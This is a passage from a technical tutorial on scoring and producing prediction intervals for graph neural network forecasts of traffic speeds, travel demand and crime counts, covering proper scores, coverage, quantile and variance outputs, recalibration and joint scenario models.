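| The narrowest on average that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

On coverage and width alone, the narrowest interval scores best. But it keeps its width down by covering few or no outcomes at the most volatile moments. When the standard deviation is 7, it extends only 2.2 to either side of the mean and would contain about a quarter of outcomes. When the standard deviation is 7.36 or higher, the interval shrinks to a single point.

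That interval also beats the true quantiles under a score that adds a fixed penalty for each miss to the interval's width. With a penalty of 18.45, it averages 4.72 and the true quantiles average 4.92, where lower is better. This score is improper because a forecaster who knows the true quantiles can get a better score by reporting something else. The interval score avoids this problem because its penalty grows with how far the outcome falls outside the interval, and misses at volatile moments are large.

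Subtracting the width from a published interval score leaves the penalty for misses. In the 15-minute comparison by Mallick and colleagues, the narrowest intervals, 5.8 mph wide, had the worst score of seven methods, 39.76, while intervals 12.42 mph wide scored 18.32. Dividing the penalties by 40 gives the average distance by which outcomes fell outside the interval, counting covered outcomes as zero. This distance was 0.85 mph for the narrow intervals and 0.15 mph for the wide ones.

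### Scoring a whole distribution

The usual score for a full predictive distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\text{CRPS}(P,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below $x$, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. For a point forecast, $X$ and $X'$ are always equal and the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so it puts point forecasts and distributions on one scale.

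Suppose a forecast gives the exact probabilities for the sensor that reads 60 mph on 70% of mornings and 25 mph on the rest. On a clear morning, $E|X-60| = 0.3\times 35 = 10.5$ and $\tfrac12E|X-X'| = 0.7\times 0.3\times 35 = 7.35$, so the CRPS is 3.15. On a jammed morning, the CRPS is $24.5-7.35 = 17.15$. The average over all mornings is 7.35 mph, compared with 10.5 for always forecasting the median of 60 and 14.7 for the mean of 49.5.

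If the forecast instead gives a probability $p$ of a clear morning, the average CRPS is

$$7.35 + 35\,(p-0.7)^2$$

which is lowest at the true value, $p=0.7$. The 7.35 is the part that no forecast can remove without better inputs, and the squared term is the cost of miscalibration.

When a model produces samples instead of a formula, averages over the samples can replace the expectations in the CRPS. Comparing every pair of samples is slow, but Waghmare and Ziegel give a version that only requires sorting them. Wu and colleagues preferred the interval score partly because the CRPS involves every quantile. The logarithmic score, also a common choice, is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it heavily penalizes a forecast that gives the outcome a very low density, even if most of its probability was close to the outcome.

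Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. The score should therefore match how the forecast will be used. The hospital should compare models on the pinball loss at the 90% level, because its costs of 9 and 1 are exactly ten times the weights in that loss, and a model with a better CRPS might still cost it more.

Scores are directly comparable only on the same set of outcomes, because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. Forecasters often adjust for this with a skill score,

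$$\text{Skill} = \frac{S_{\text{ref}}-S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{ref}}-S_{\text{ideal}}}$$

where the reference might be the historical distribution for that time of week. Skill is 1 for an ideal forecast and 0 for one no better than the reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

### Average, conditional and joint coverage

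The coverage formula above averages over all nodes and times. If intervals cover 97% of outcomes in 80% of hours and 62% in the other 20%, the average is $0.8\times 0.97 + 0.2\times 0.62 = 0.90$. If those 20% are rush hours, anyone who relies on the intervals during rush hour faces a 38% chance of a miss instead of 10%.

Conditional coverage is coverage in given conditions. With $X$ for the inputs and $C(X)$ for the interval, the two requirements are

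$$\text{average:}\quad P\left(Y\in C(X)\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad P\left(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\right)\ge 1-\alpha \;\text{ for almost every } x$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose 95% intervals for the effect of a drug are right for 95% of patients overall. The intervals could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage among older patients is high enough to keep the average at 95%.

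Real networks show milder versions of this. In Yang and colleagues' forecasts of New York taxi demand, one method with a 90% target covered 89.1% of outcomes on average but 73.4% in its worst region. Some of that gap must be chance, because the worst of many regions will usually fall below the target even if all are well calibrated. But each region had about 1,400 outcomes a month. If misses were independent, chance alone would lower coverage in the worst of 200 such regions only to about 88%.

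Coverage can also change over time. In *OmniST*, Vashishtha (2026) put fixed-width intervals around air pollution forecasts for Delhi, again with a 90% target. They covered 76% of outcomes over the test year, but only 50% late in the year. An adaptive version raised average coverage to 89% but widened the intervals. Its coverage was 96% late in the year, so it must have been below 89% before then.

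Joint coverage is the probability that all nodes fall inside their intervals at the same time:

$$P\left(Y_{t,i}\in C_{t,i}\ \text{for every } i=1,\dots,N\right)$$

With 90% coverage at each of METR-LA's 207 sensors, an average of about 21 readings fall outside their intervals at each time step. The probability that all 207 intervals hold would be $0.9^{207}$, or about 3 in 10 billion, if misses were independent, and 90% if all sensors always missed together. The true probability lies somewhere in between, since a jam affects neighbouring sensors, but each sensor's coverage alone isn't enough to calculate it.

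The kind of coverage needed depends on the decision. A driver passing one sensor needs good coverage there in the current conditions. Control-room operators who want an alarm when any sensor's reading leaves its expected range need joint coverage, or they will get an alarm at practically every step. A crude way to achieve joint coverage is to divide the permitted 10% of misses among the sensors. Intervals at the 99.95% level for each sensor guarantee at least 90% joint coverage no matter how the misses depend on one another, but with normal errors they are more than twice as wide as 90% intervals.

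### Reliability diagrams and breakdowns

A reliability diagram shows calibration at many nominal levels at once. The analyst computes intervals at several levels, for example from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and plots the observed coverage of each against its nominal level. Calibrated intervals give points near the diagonal. Points below it mean the intervals are too narrow, and points above it mean they are too wide.

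Plotting single quantiles, with the share of outcomes below each one on the vertical axis, is often better. A 90% interval for road speed might miss 9% of outcomes on the low side and 1% on the high side. Its coverage is then exactly right, but speeds fall below the supposed 5% quantile almost twice as often as they should, so the interval understates the risk of jams.

A diagram drawn from all the data still shows only average coverage. Intervals with 97% coverage in most hours and 62% in the rest could sit on the diagonal at the 90% level. Analysts should therefore also break coverage down by node, hour of the day and horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). For example, errors are larger at 60 minutes than at 15, so a single width for all horizons covers too much at 15 minutes and too little at 60.

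Coverage estimates become unreliable when the test data is split too finely. METR-LA's 24 test days give almost 290 readings for one sensor between 8:00 and 9:00, but prediction intervals for the same morning tend to miss together. With only 24 independent outcomes, one per day, a sensor's measured coverage could easily be 80% when its true coverage is 90%.

### What a finite record can't verify

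The inputs to a traffic forecast are a dozen recent readings from each of 207 sensors, and that exact combination will almost certainly never recur. The record holds at most one outcome for each combination, which is too few to measure how often the interval would contain the outcome, so no finite record can verify coverage for every combination. Analysts have to group similar combinations, and average coverage within a group can hide differences just as the overall average does.

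A method also cannot guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a known proof that any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous input. They then considered a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Using 99.5% intervals for every case meets this requirement, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 0.5% of all cases and so at most 5% of the group. With normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group and every distribution. Guarantees for a limited collection of groups, chosen in advance, can allow narrower intervals.

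Researchers are still working out how to measure conditional coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this "a key missing piece" and proposes measures that gave misleading results less often than existing ones in its experiments.

Prediction intervals are hardest to score for rare events, where errors often do the most harm and data are often scarcest. Suppose the record contains ten storms and the 90% intervals contained the observed value in eight of them. That result has a probability of 19% if the true coverage in storms is 90%, and 23% if it is 70%, so it barely distinguishes between the two. A storm slows much of the network at once, so pooling readings from 207 sensors during one storm provides far fewer than 207 independent tests.

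## Learning the spread of outcomes at each node

The simplest way to get an interval from a graph forecaster is to change its readout and loss, while the encoder and message passing can stay the same. For each node and time step, the readout produces two or more numbers instead of one, which describe either a distribution or the ends of an interval.

### A mean and a variance

The oldest version assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ both depend on the inputs. The readout gives both numbers, and a function such as $\ln(1+e^c)$ keeps the variance positive. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome $y$. Without its constant, it is

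$$L = \tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalizes a large variance whatever the residual, and the second penalizes a small variance when the residual is large. For inputs of a given kind, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared residual. The 95% interval is then $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$.

The average squared residual includes any error in the predicted mean. Suppose speeds at a sensor vary around 40 mph with a standard deviation of 3, but the network forecasts a mean of 44. The best $\sigma$ for that mean is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The interval will be centred 4 mph too high, and its width will include the network's error as if it were noise in the traffic.

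More training should correct the mean, but this loss can slow the correction. Its gradient with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. If one reading has a residual of 10 mph and another has a residual of 1 mph, and the variance already matches the squared residual at each, the gradients are $10/100=0.1$ and $1/1=1$. The reading that the network already fits well then has ten times the influence of the other, whereas under squared error it would have a tenth.

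In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed how bad this can get. They trained a network on a sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates, it still hadn't fitted part of the curve and predicted a large variance there instead. A network trained on squared error fitted the whole curve in a hundred thousand updates. On a second dataset, on predicting how objects move, the points with high predicted variance were the ones that mattered most. The onset of a traffic jam is also both hard to predict and important, so a network could plausibly underfit it in the same way.

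Their fix, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and setting $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend $\beta=0.5$, which gives the two readings above equal influence.

Yet down-weighting noisy points can also help. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a scale output to three existing forecasters of electricity prices and compared only their point forecasts. Errors fell in 28 of 30 comparisons across five markets. The one graph model's average squared error fell by 16.5% and its average absolute error by 11%. Cataldo used β-NLL for the other two models and, for the graph model, the likelihood of a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. These results may not conflict with those of Seitzer and colleagues. Giving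 large residuals less weight makes sense when they come from real noise, such as price spikes that nobody could foresee, but not when they come from a pattern the network hasn't learned yet. The loss can't distinguish the two cases, and Cataldo leaves open when a scale output helps.

Another problem is that a network with enough parameters can reproduce its training outcomes exactly, including the noise. The residuals then shrink to zero, and so does the best-fitting variance. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that many existing training methods work well if the modeller rescales the variances afterwards on held-out data. Without that step, the variances were near zero.

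Jordahn and colleagues propose training the network on squared error alone, freezing it, and then fitting a small linear variance output on held-out data. This output takes input from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one, because the last layer may have discarded information that matters only for the spread. The method in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) also protects the mean prediction, by stopping the variance output from influencing the shared layers, but Jordahn and colleagues argue that those layers may then be poor inputs for predicting variance. On most of the molecular properties they tested, their method had the best likelihood of the methods compared, with the same point accuracy as the frozen network.

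None of these repairs changes the shape of the distribution, which is often wrong for road speeds. Traffic moving freely at 60 mph can't speed up much, but it can slow down by 40 mph. Suppose a sensor reads 60 mph on 95% of mornings and 25 mph on the other 5%, and nothing in the inputs indicates which to expect. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 58.25 mph and a standard deviation of 7.6 mph, so its 95% interval runs from 43 to 73 mph. That interval covers 95% of readings, but it misses every jam and includes speeds above 60 mph that never occur. Its average interval score is 66.5, whereas an interval from 25 to 60 mph would score 35 (lower is better).

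### Quantiles

A network can learn the 25-to-60 interval by outputting quantiles directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution. Each output is trained on the pinball loss for its own quantile level. Suppose the output for the 5% quantile is 50 mph. The loss is $0.95\times10=9.5$ if the sensor records 40 mph, and $0.05\times10=0.5$ if it records 60 mph. An outcome below the forecast adds 19 times as much loss as one equally far above, so the average loss is lowest when one outcome in twenty falls below the forecast.

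This is easy to add to an existing model. *Adaptive Modeling of Uncertainties for Traffic Forecasting*, by Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), describes a framework called QuanTraffic that attaches one linear layer to a finished design and trains it with the pinball loss. They tried it on five traffic forecasters and seven datasets. Their motivating case is an ambulance choosing between routes. The route with the shortest expected time, 13 minutes, is the wrong choice if its worst case is much worse than that of a slower but steadier road. (QuanTraffic also corrects its intervals after training, with a form of conformal prediction.)

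A small change in the probability of a jam can shift a quantile sharply. If jams came on 2% of mornings instead of 5%, the 2.5% quantile would be 60 mph and the interval would exclude jam speeds. Extreme quantiles also depend on few observations. METR-LA, the Los Angeles traffic dataset, has about 83 days of training data, so only about two of the 8:00 readings at any one sensor should fall below the 2.5% quantile. The network therefore has to learn from other sensors and times of day as well.

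Separately trained quantiles can also cross, because the pinball loss for one level doesn't depend on the output for another. For example, a 5% quantile of 58 mph and a 10% quantile of 57 mph imply a negative probability of a speed between 57 and 58 mph. One remedy is to have the network output the lowest quantile and the positive gaps between successive quantiles, which makes crossing impossible.

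Another approach trains all levels at once. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (Park, Song and Lim, 2026) describes one version, simultaneous quantile regression, by Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2019). The level $q$ becomes an extra input to the network, and each training step draws a random $q$ between 0 and 1 and applies the pinball loss for that level. After training, the same network can predict any quantile. Averaged over all levels, the pinball loss is half the CRPS, so this amounts to training on the CRPS. Crossing becomes less common because the levels share one function, but it can still happen.

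### Both bounds at once

The interval score can itself serve as the loss. In their 2021 benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave the network three outputs, a lower bound $l$, an upper bound $u$ and a point forecast $f$, and trained them together on

$$L = S_\alpha(l,u;y) + |y-f|$$

where $S_\alpha$ is the interval score. The best bounds are the same quantiles that the pinball loss would give. What differs is the balance of the training. At the 95% level, an outcome 10 mph below the lower bound adds 400 to the loss, while an error of 10 mph in the point forecast adds 10. The outputs share most of the network, so rare misses can dominate what it learns.

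As with quantiles at fixed levels, a user who wants 80% intervals instead of 95% has to retrain the network. Overfitting is also just as hard to avoid. The pinball loss and the interval score both reach zero when every bound equals the training outcome, so minimising either one pushes a network that can memorise its training data towards intervals of zero width.

### Counts with many zeros

Some models forecast counts, such as trips, crashes or crimes, and at fine resolution most of these counts are zero. *Uncertainty Quantification of Sparse Travel Demand Prediction with Spatial-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) forecasts for-hire trips between 67 zones of Manhattan. Each of the graph's 4,489 nodes is a pair of zones, an origin and a destination. When trips are counted in five-minute periods, 88% of the counts are zero.

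Their model, STZINB-GNN, outputs three numbers per node and time step: $n$ and $p$, which define a negative binomial distribution, and $\pi$, the probability of an extra zero. The negative binomial is a distribution over counts that allows the variance to exceed the mean. The probability of $k$ trips is

$$P(k) = \begin{cases}\pi + (1-\pi)\,p^n & \text{if } k=0\\[4pt] (1-\pi)\dbinom{k+n-1}{n-1}(1-p)^k p^n & \text{if } k>0\end{cases}$$

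With $\pi=0.7$, $n=1$ and $p=0.5$, for example, the probability of no trips is $0.7+0.3\times0.5=0.85$, and the probability of two trips is 0.0375. Training minimises minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed count, here 0.16 for no trips and 3.28 for two. (The loss printed in the paper adds the logarithms of the two parts of the zero case instead of taking the logarithm of their sum, which the paper calls an approximation.)

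The table gives the average width, in trips, of intervals from the 10% to the 90% quantile. All four models use the same graph network and differ only in the output distribution.

| Period | Zeros in data | Zero-inflated negative binomial | Negative binomial | Normal | Truncated normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 88% | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 15 min | 70% | 0.60 | 2.28 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
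| 60 min | 50% | 3.28 | 5.75 | 2.28 | 1.59 |

Zhuang and colleagues' results table has no coverage figures for the narrow five-minute intervals they count as a success. Width alone is a poor guide with this many zeros. A model that predicted "between 0 and 0 trips" for every pair would have zero-width intervals that covered about 88% of outcomes, more than the nominal 80%, but it would miss every trip. The better evidence for the extra-zero parameter is that the model scored best at reproducing the zeros in all three periods, although the plain negative binomial had smaller point errors in all three.

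*Uncertainty Quantification via Spatial-Temporal Tweedie Model* (2023), a paper on travel demand, argues that zero-inflated models still fit rare large counts badly. It replaces the two-part formula with a Tweedie distribution, a single distribution that can have both a spike at zero and a long tail.

The choice is different for busier places. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used their Prob-GNN framework to forecast 15-minute ridership at 141 Chicago rail stations and ridesharing trips in 59 census tracts. They kept only tracts with more than 30 trips an hour, so zeros were much less of an issue. They trained the networks on data from August 2019 to mid-February 2020 and first tested them on data from 2 to 15 March 2020. The intervals have a nominal level of 95%. Calibration error is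 the area between the observed and ideal lines in a reliability diagram.

| Output distribution | Rail: coverage | Rail: width | Rail: calibration error | Rail: MAE | Ridesharing: coverage | Ridesharing: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, same variance everywhere | 97.9% | 64.5 | 0.146 | 7.64 | 97.7% | 42.6 |
| Poisson | 84.9% | 18.0 | 0.075 | 7.18 | 82.7% | 15.5 |
| Normal | 96.5% | 39.0 | 0.049 | 7.67 | 93.3% | 27.3 |
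| Normal, truncated at zero | 95.6% | 39.4 | 0.021 | 7.61 | 95.2% | 30.6 |
| Laplace | 97.0% | 43.5 | 0.026 | 7.52 | 96.5% | 34.1 |

The Poisson distribution, which seems a natural choice for counts, gave the best point forecasts in the table on rail, but its intervals were less than half as wide as they needed to be. A Poisson variance always equals the mean, so a forecast of 40 riders has a standard deviation of 6.3, however large the station's past errors were. Real ridership doesn't follow that rule. Wang and colleagues found that stations were busier in the morning peak than at midday but generally less uncertain, probably because commuters travel regularly.

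Across the distributions in this table, the point errors varied by less than 7%, while the calibration error on rail varied by a factor of seven. Swapping the type of graph layer mattered much less, changing the likelihood by under 3% for every distribution except the Poisson. These results come from one study in one city, but they suggest that someone who wants good intervals should work on the output distribution before trying another architecture.

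### QpiGNN: bounds without quantile levels

QpiGNN, which Park and colleagues published in May 2026, returns to two outputs, a centre $\hat y_v$ and a positive half-width $\hat d_v$ for each node $v$. The interval is $\hat y_v \pm \hat d_v$. The network never receives a quantile level as input. Its loss for a target coverage of $1-\alpha$ is

$$L = \left(\hat c-(1-\alpha)\right)^2 + \hat\ell_{\text{viol}} + \lambda\,\overline{w}$$

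where $\hat c$ is the share of training nodes inside their intervals, $\hat\ell_{\text{viol}}$ is the average distance by which outcomes fall outside, $\overline{w}$ is the average width, and $\lambda$ sets how much width costs. Since $\hat c$ is a count, a small change in one bound usually leaves it unchanged, so the violation term has to supply the finer signal.

Without its first term, the coverage term, and with $\lambda=\alpha/2$, this loss is exactly the interval score multiplied by $\alpha/2$. For 90% intervals, that means $\lambda=0.05$. The best values in the experiments lay between 0.2 and 0.5, which gives width at least four times as much weight, so the coverage term has to stop the intervals from shrinking. But because that term concerns only average coverage, a network can satisfy it while covering the most volatile nodes poorly, as the narrowest intervals did in Gneiting and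 Raftery's simulation, though the violation term discourages this.

Park and colleagues prove that coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ as the number of nodes $N$ grows, with a typical deviation of order $1/\sqrt N$. They assume that the noise is bounded and only weakly dependent across nodes, that the nodes' internal representations stay diverse, and that the centre and half-width converge to their correct values. The last assumption includes most of what a user would want proved. They also prove that the width is near the minimum possible, but only when outcomes are symmetric around the centre, which they are not in the jam example.

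Across nine synthetic and ten real datasets with a 90% coverage target, QpiGNN's reported coverage was on average 22% higher than that of the competing methods, and its intervals were 50% narrower. Some competing methods covered nearly every outcome by using extremely wide intervals, so the comparison with other quantile-style methods is more informative. The table gives coverage and interval width for four of the real datasets. Relaxed quantile regression, like QpiGNN, learns two bounds without quantile levels, but it uses a different loss.

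| Dataset | Simultaneous quantile regression | Relaxed quantile regression | QpiGNN, tuned $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim (roads) | 88%, 0.32 | 85%, 0.50 | 93%, 0.40 |
| Chicago (roads) | 87%, 0.21 | 88%, 0.30 | 98%, 0.36 |
| Unemployment (US counties) | 87%, 0.33 | 90%, 0.38 | 100%, 0.73 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 22%, 0.01 | 89%, 0.15 | 96%, 0.18 |

QpiGNN did not collapse on Squirrel and three similar graphs, as simultaneous quantile regression did. On the unemployment data, however, its 90% intervals covered 100% of outcomes, while relaxed quantile regression hit the 90% target with intervals about half as wide. QpiGNN did well if the aim is never to fall below the target, but covering too much is still a calibration error.

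All 19 datasets are static graphs with one value to predict at each node. None of the tests involved forecasting a time series, and Park and colleagues list graphs that change over time as unexplored. So there is no direct evidence yet of how well QpiGNN would perform on 60-minute traffic-speed forecasts, where errors at neighbouring times are similar and conditions change.

### Recalibration after training

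Whatever the output, a modeller can compare it with held-out data and correct it without retraining the network. For a normal distribution the simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one factor $s$. The likelihood on the held-out data is best when

$$s^2 = \text{average of } \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the hospital's model reports a standard deviation of 5 and the true value is always 15, this gives $s=3$ and solves the problem.

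A more flexible version adjusts the predicted quantiles. For each quantile level, the modeller measures the share of held-out outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile. If only 88% fall below the predicted 95% quantile, but 95% fall below the predicted 98.5% quantile, the model should report the latter as its 95% quantile. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve to these pairs of levels and observed shares, while Platt scaling fits a smooth function with a few parameters.

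These corrections fix calibration only on average. Suppose the hospital's true standard deviation is 5 on calm days and 15 on unsettled days, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the model always predicts 5. The best single scaling factor is 2.24, which makes the recalibrated standard deviation 11.2 every day. The 90% intervals then cover almost 100% of outcomes on calm days and 78% on unsettled days. Average coverage is 89%, so the reliability diagram looks fine at the 90% level.

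One way to do better is to recalibrate different kinds of forecast separately. *SAUC* (Zhuang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) did this for sparse counts. It converted three spatiotemporal GNNs to negative binomial outputs, then split the held-out forecasts into those with a predicted mean below 0.5, which round to zero, and the rest. It divided each group into finer bins and fitted linear quantile regressions within each bin at the 5% and 95% levels, with the predicted mean as input. The resulting lines replace the model's own bounds.

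The tests used Chicago crime reports and traffic crashes, counted hourly, every eight hours, daily and weekly. To measure calibration, Zhuang and colleagues grouped forecasts with similar interval widths and compared each group's typical error with the error its width implied. SAUC's calibration error was about 23% lower on average than the next best method's. For hourly crashes, where 96% of the entries are zero, SAUC cut one model's calibration error from 0.58 to 0.17, while ordinary quantile regression cut it to 0.39. Rescaling with a single learned parameter raised it to 1.39. With weekly totals, which contain few zeros, SAUC had little or no advantage.

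The implied errors are less reliable because the conversion from width uses a constant that is correct for a normal distribution, and these counts are far from normal. The paper also reports a 20% improvement on cases where the true count was zero, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows in advance which cases those are, and a method can do well on them by biasing its predictions towards zero. The coverage results are easier to interpret. Coverage was below the 90% target for all models and datasets before recalibration, and moved closer to it afterwards.

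Recalibration also relies on the held-out period resembling the future. Judging by the split proportions, the calibration period for the crash data ran from roughly March 2020 to August 2021, during the pandemic. The correction still helped afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring. Conformal prediction, covered later, is a related correction with a coverage guarantee under stated assumptions.

### Unfamiliar inputs

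With any of these outputs, the predicted spread may not widen when the inputs are unlike the training data. The network learns the spread as a function of its inputs, and the losses above constrain that function only on the training inputs. If a road closure or a snowstorm produces readings unlike those in the training data, the network extrapolates the spread just as it extrapolates the mean, so the spread may be wide or narrow.

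Jordahn and colleagues argue that predicted variances may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, because training can compress a network's internal representations until quite different inputs have almost the same vector. An unfamiliar input may then receive the variance of a familiar one. A smooth two-class classifier must at least pass through uncertain probabilities between one class and the other, but a network with separate outputs for mean and variance has no such constraint.

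The problem appeared when Park and colleagues trained QpiGNN on one type of synthetic graph and tested it on another. Networks trained on simple graphs such as trees had coverage below 20% on some irregular graphs, against a target of 90%.

Wang and colleagues tested Prob-GNN networks trained before the pandemic on the two weeks from 16 March 2020, when Chicago's ridership fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level. The average error of the point forecasts for rail rose from about 18% of ridership to more than 90%. The 95% intervals from the truncated normal distribution still covered 95.2% of rail outcomes, and they concluded that the networks' uncertainty predictions stayed accurate.

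However, the same model's calibration error rose from 0.021 to 0.176, so the quantiles inside the interval were badly off. Stations averaged fewer than five riders per period and the intervals were 16.5 riders wide, so the intervals must have started close to zero, leaving little room for an outcome to fall below them. An agency that used only the 95% interval would have noticed little wrong, but the 80% quantile would have been a less reliable basis for setting train frequencies than it was in February. For ridesharing, the ordinary normal distribution covered only 88.1% of outcomes.

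## Forecasting all nodes together

The uncertainty in a whole trip's travel time depends on whether delays at different places tend to occur together. Separate intervals for each sensor don't contain this information, even if a traffic model has learned the right spread for every sensor.

### A route with ten links

Suppose a route has ten road links, and the forecast error for the travel time on each link has a standard deviation of one minute. If the errors on any two links have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error for the whole trip is

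$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{trip}) = 10 + 90\rho$$

The 10 is the sum of the links' variances. There are 90 ordered pairs of different links, and each adds a covariance of $\rho$. If delays are independent, the trip's standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2 minutes. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is $\sqrt{55}$, or 7.4 minutes. Each link's interval is the same in both cases.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and someone wants to arrive late only one time in forty. If they assume the errors are independent, they add $1.96\times 3.2 = 6.2$ minutes to the expected travel time. If the correlation is really 0.5, they will be late one time in five, and they need to add 14.5 minutes instead. Adding up the margins of the ten 95% intervals gives 19.6 minutes, which is more than they need.

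No single adjustment to the intervals fixes this, because correlation makes some quantities more certain. The difference between the delays on two links has a standard deviation of 1.4 minutes if they are independent, but only 1.0 if their correlation is 0.5. The separate intervals therefore overstate a driver's uncertainty about which link is faster.

A joint forecast has to capture the correlation between forecast errors, not between raw speeds. Speeds at most sensors fall together every rush hour, but a good forecast already accounts for that. The remaining errors come from surprises, such as a crash that delays several links at once. Because a driver reaches the last link of a route later than the first, the forecast also has to capture how errors at different times are correlated. Correlated errors matter in the same way when forecasting the total number of patients in a region or the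 total load on a power grid.

### Predicting a covariance matrix

One solution is for the network to output a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with each node's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If $w$ is a list with 1 for every link on a route and 0 for the rest, the variance of the trip is $w^\top\Sigma w$, so one matrix serves every possible route. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a multivariate normal distribution,

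$$L = \tfrac12\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac12\,(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

The second term depends on the pattern of the residuals as well as their size. For two links with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the term is 0.67 if both trips take a minute longer than forecast, and 2 if one takes a minute longer and the other a minute less.

UQGNN, Yu and colleagues' model for taxi, bus and bicycle traffic, outputs a covariance matrix of this kind. Its nodes are city regions, each with several counts, such as taxi trips and bus trips. The graph layers combine a region's counts with those of nearby regions and share information between the kinds of trip. Convolutions combine information across the last twelve time steps. The model multiplies the two resulting vectors element by element, and two output blocks turn the product into the means and half of the covariance matrix.

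With five kinds of trip, that half has 15 numbers. The model copies them into a symmetric matrix, raises any eigenvalue below a small minimum to that minimum, and rebuilds the matrix. This ensures that no combination of counts has a negative variance.

Yu and colleagues tested one-step-ahead forecasts on four datasets. The largest covers five kinds of trip in 491 regions of Shenzhen, recorded hourly from January to June 2019. The table gives the CRPS (lower is better) for three of the datasets. The version with separate normal distributions has no covariances.

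| Dataset | UQGNN | UQGNN with separate normals | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, five kinds of trip | 8.40 | 10.58 | 9.56 |
| New York, three kinds of trip | 5.88 | 6.55 | 5.97 |
| Chicago, taxis, bicycles and crime | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Learning the covariances seems to have helped even with forecasts of single counts. In Shenzhen, using separate normals also raised the average point error from 9.7 to 12.3. But the CRPS scores each count by itself, so the table doesn't show whether the covariances are right. Scoring forecasts of the total number of trips leaving a region would test them directly. The paper also gives interval widths without coverage, and defines the width as 1.96 standard deviations, half the width of a 95% interval.

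UQGNN can't help with the ten-link route, because its covariances connect different counts within one region, not counts in different regions. Yu and colleagues say that a matrix for all 491 regions, with 241,081 entries per time step, is infeasible. Learning this matrix may be harder than computing it, because about half of the entries are distinct and the training data cover only about 3,500 hours. A smaller alternative is to describe each region by its own variance and its response to, say, ten shared factors, which takes 5,401 numbers.

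### Drawing whole scenarios with DiffSTG

A model can also generate scenarios, each with a value for every node and time step. To find the uncertainty in a trip's duration, a user adds up the travel times along the route in each scenario and looks at how the totals vary. This works for any question about the network, including ones nobody considered during training, and the outcomes need not follow a normal distribution.

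DiffSTG, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSTG*, describe as the first diffusion model for spatiotemporal graphs, draws such scenarios. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and then creates new data by starting from pure noise. During training, DiffSTG takes a block $x_0$ with twelve past and twelve future readings at every node, and mixes it with random normal noise $\epsilon$:

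$$x_n = \sqrt{\alpha_n}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_n}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $n$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha_n$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as $n$ grows. With $\alpha_n=0.64$, for example, a reading of 2 (in standardised units) and a noise value of −1 give a noisy reading of $0.8\times2-0.6=1$. The network takes the noisy block, the step number, the graph and a clean copy of the past readings as input, and is trained to estimate the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and this estimate.

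DiffSTG starts each forecast from a block of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, which gives a rough version of the clean block, and the method then mixes in slightly less noise than before. After up to 200 steps, the future half of the block is one scenario, and starting again from different noise gives another. The network compresses the series to coarser time steps and expands it again, passing messages between neighbouring nodes along the way. It therefore removes noise from all nodes together, so a scenario can contain a traffic jam that spans several sensors.

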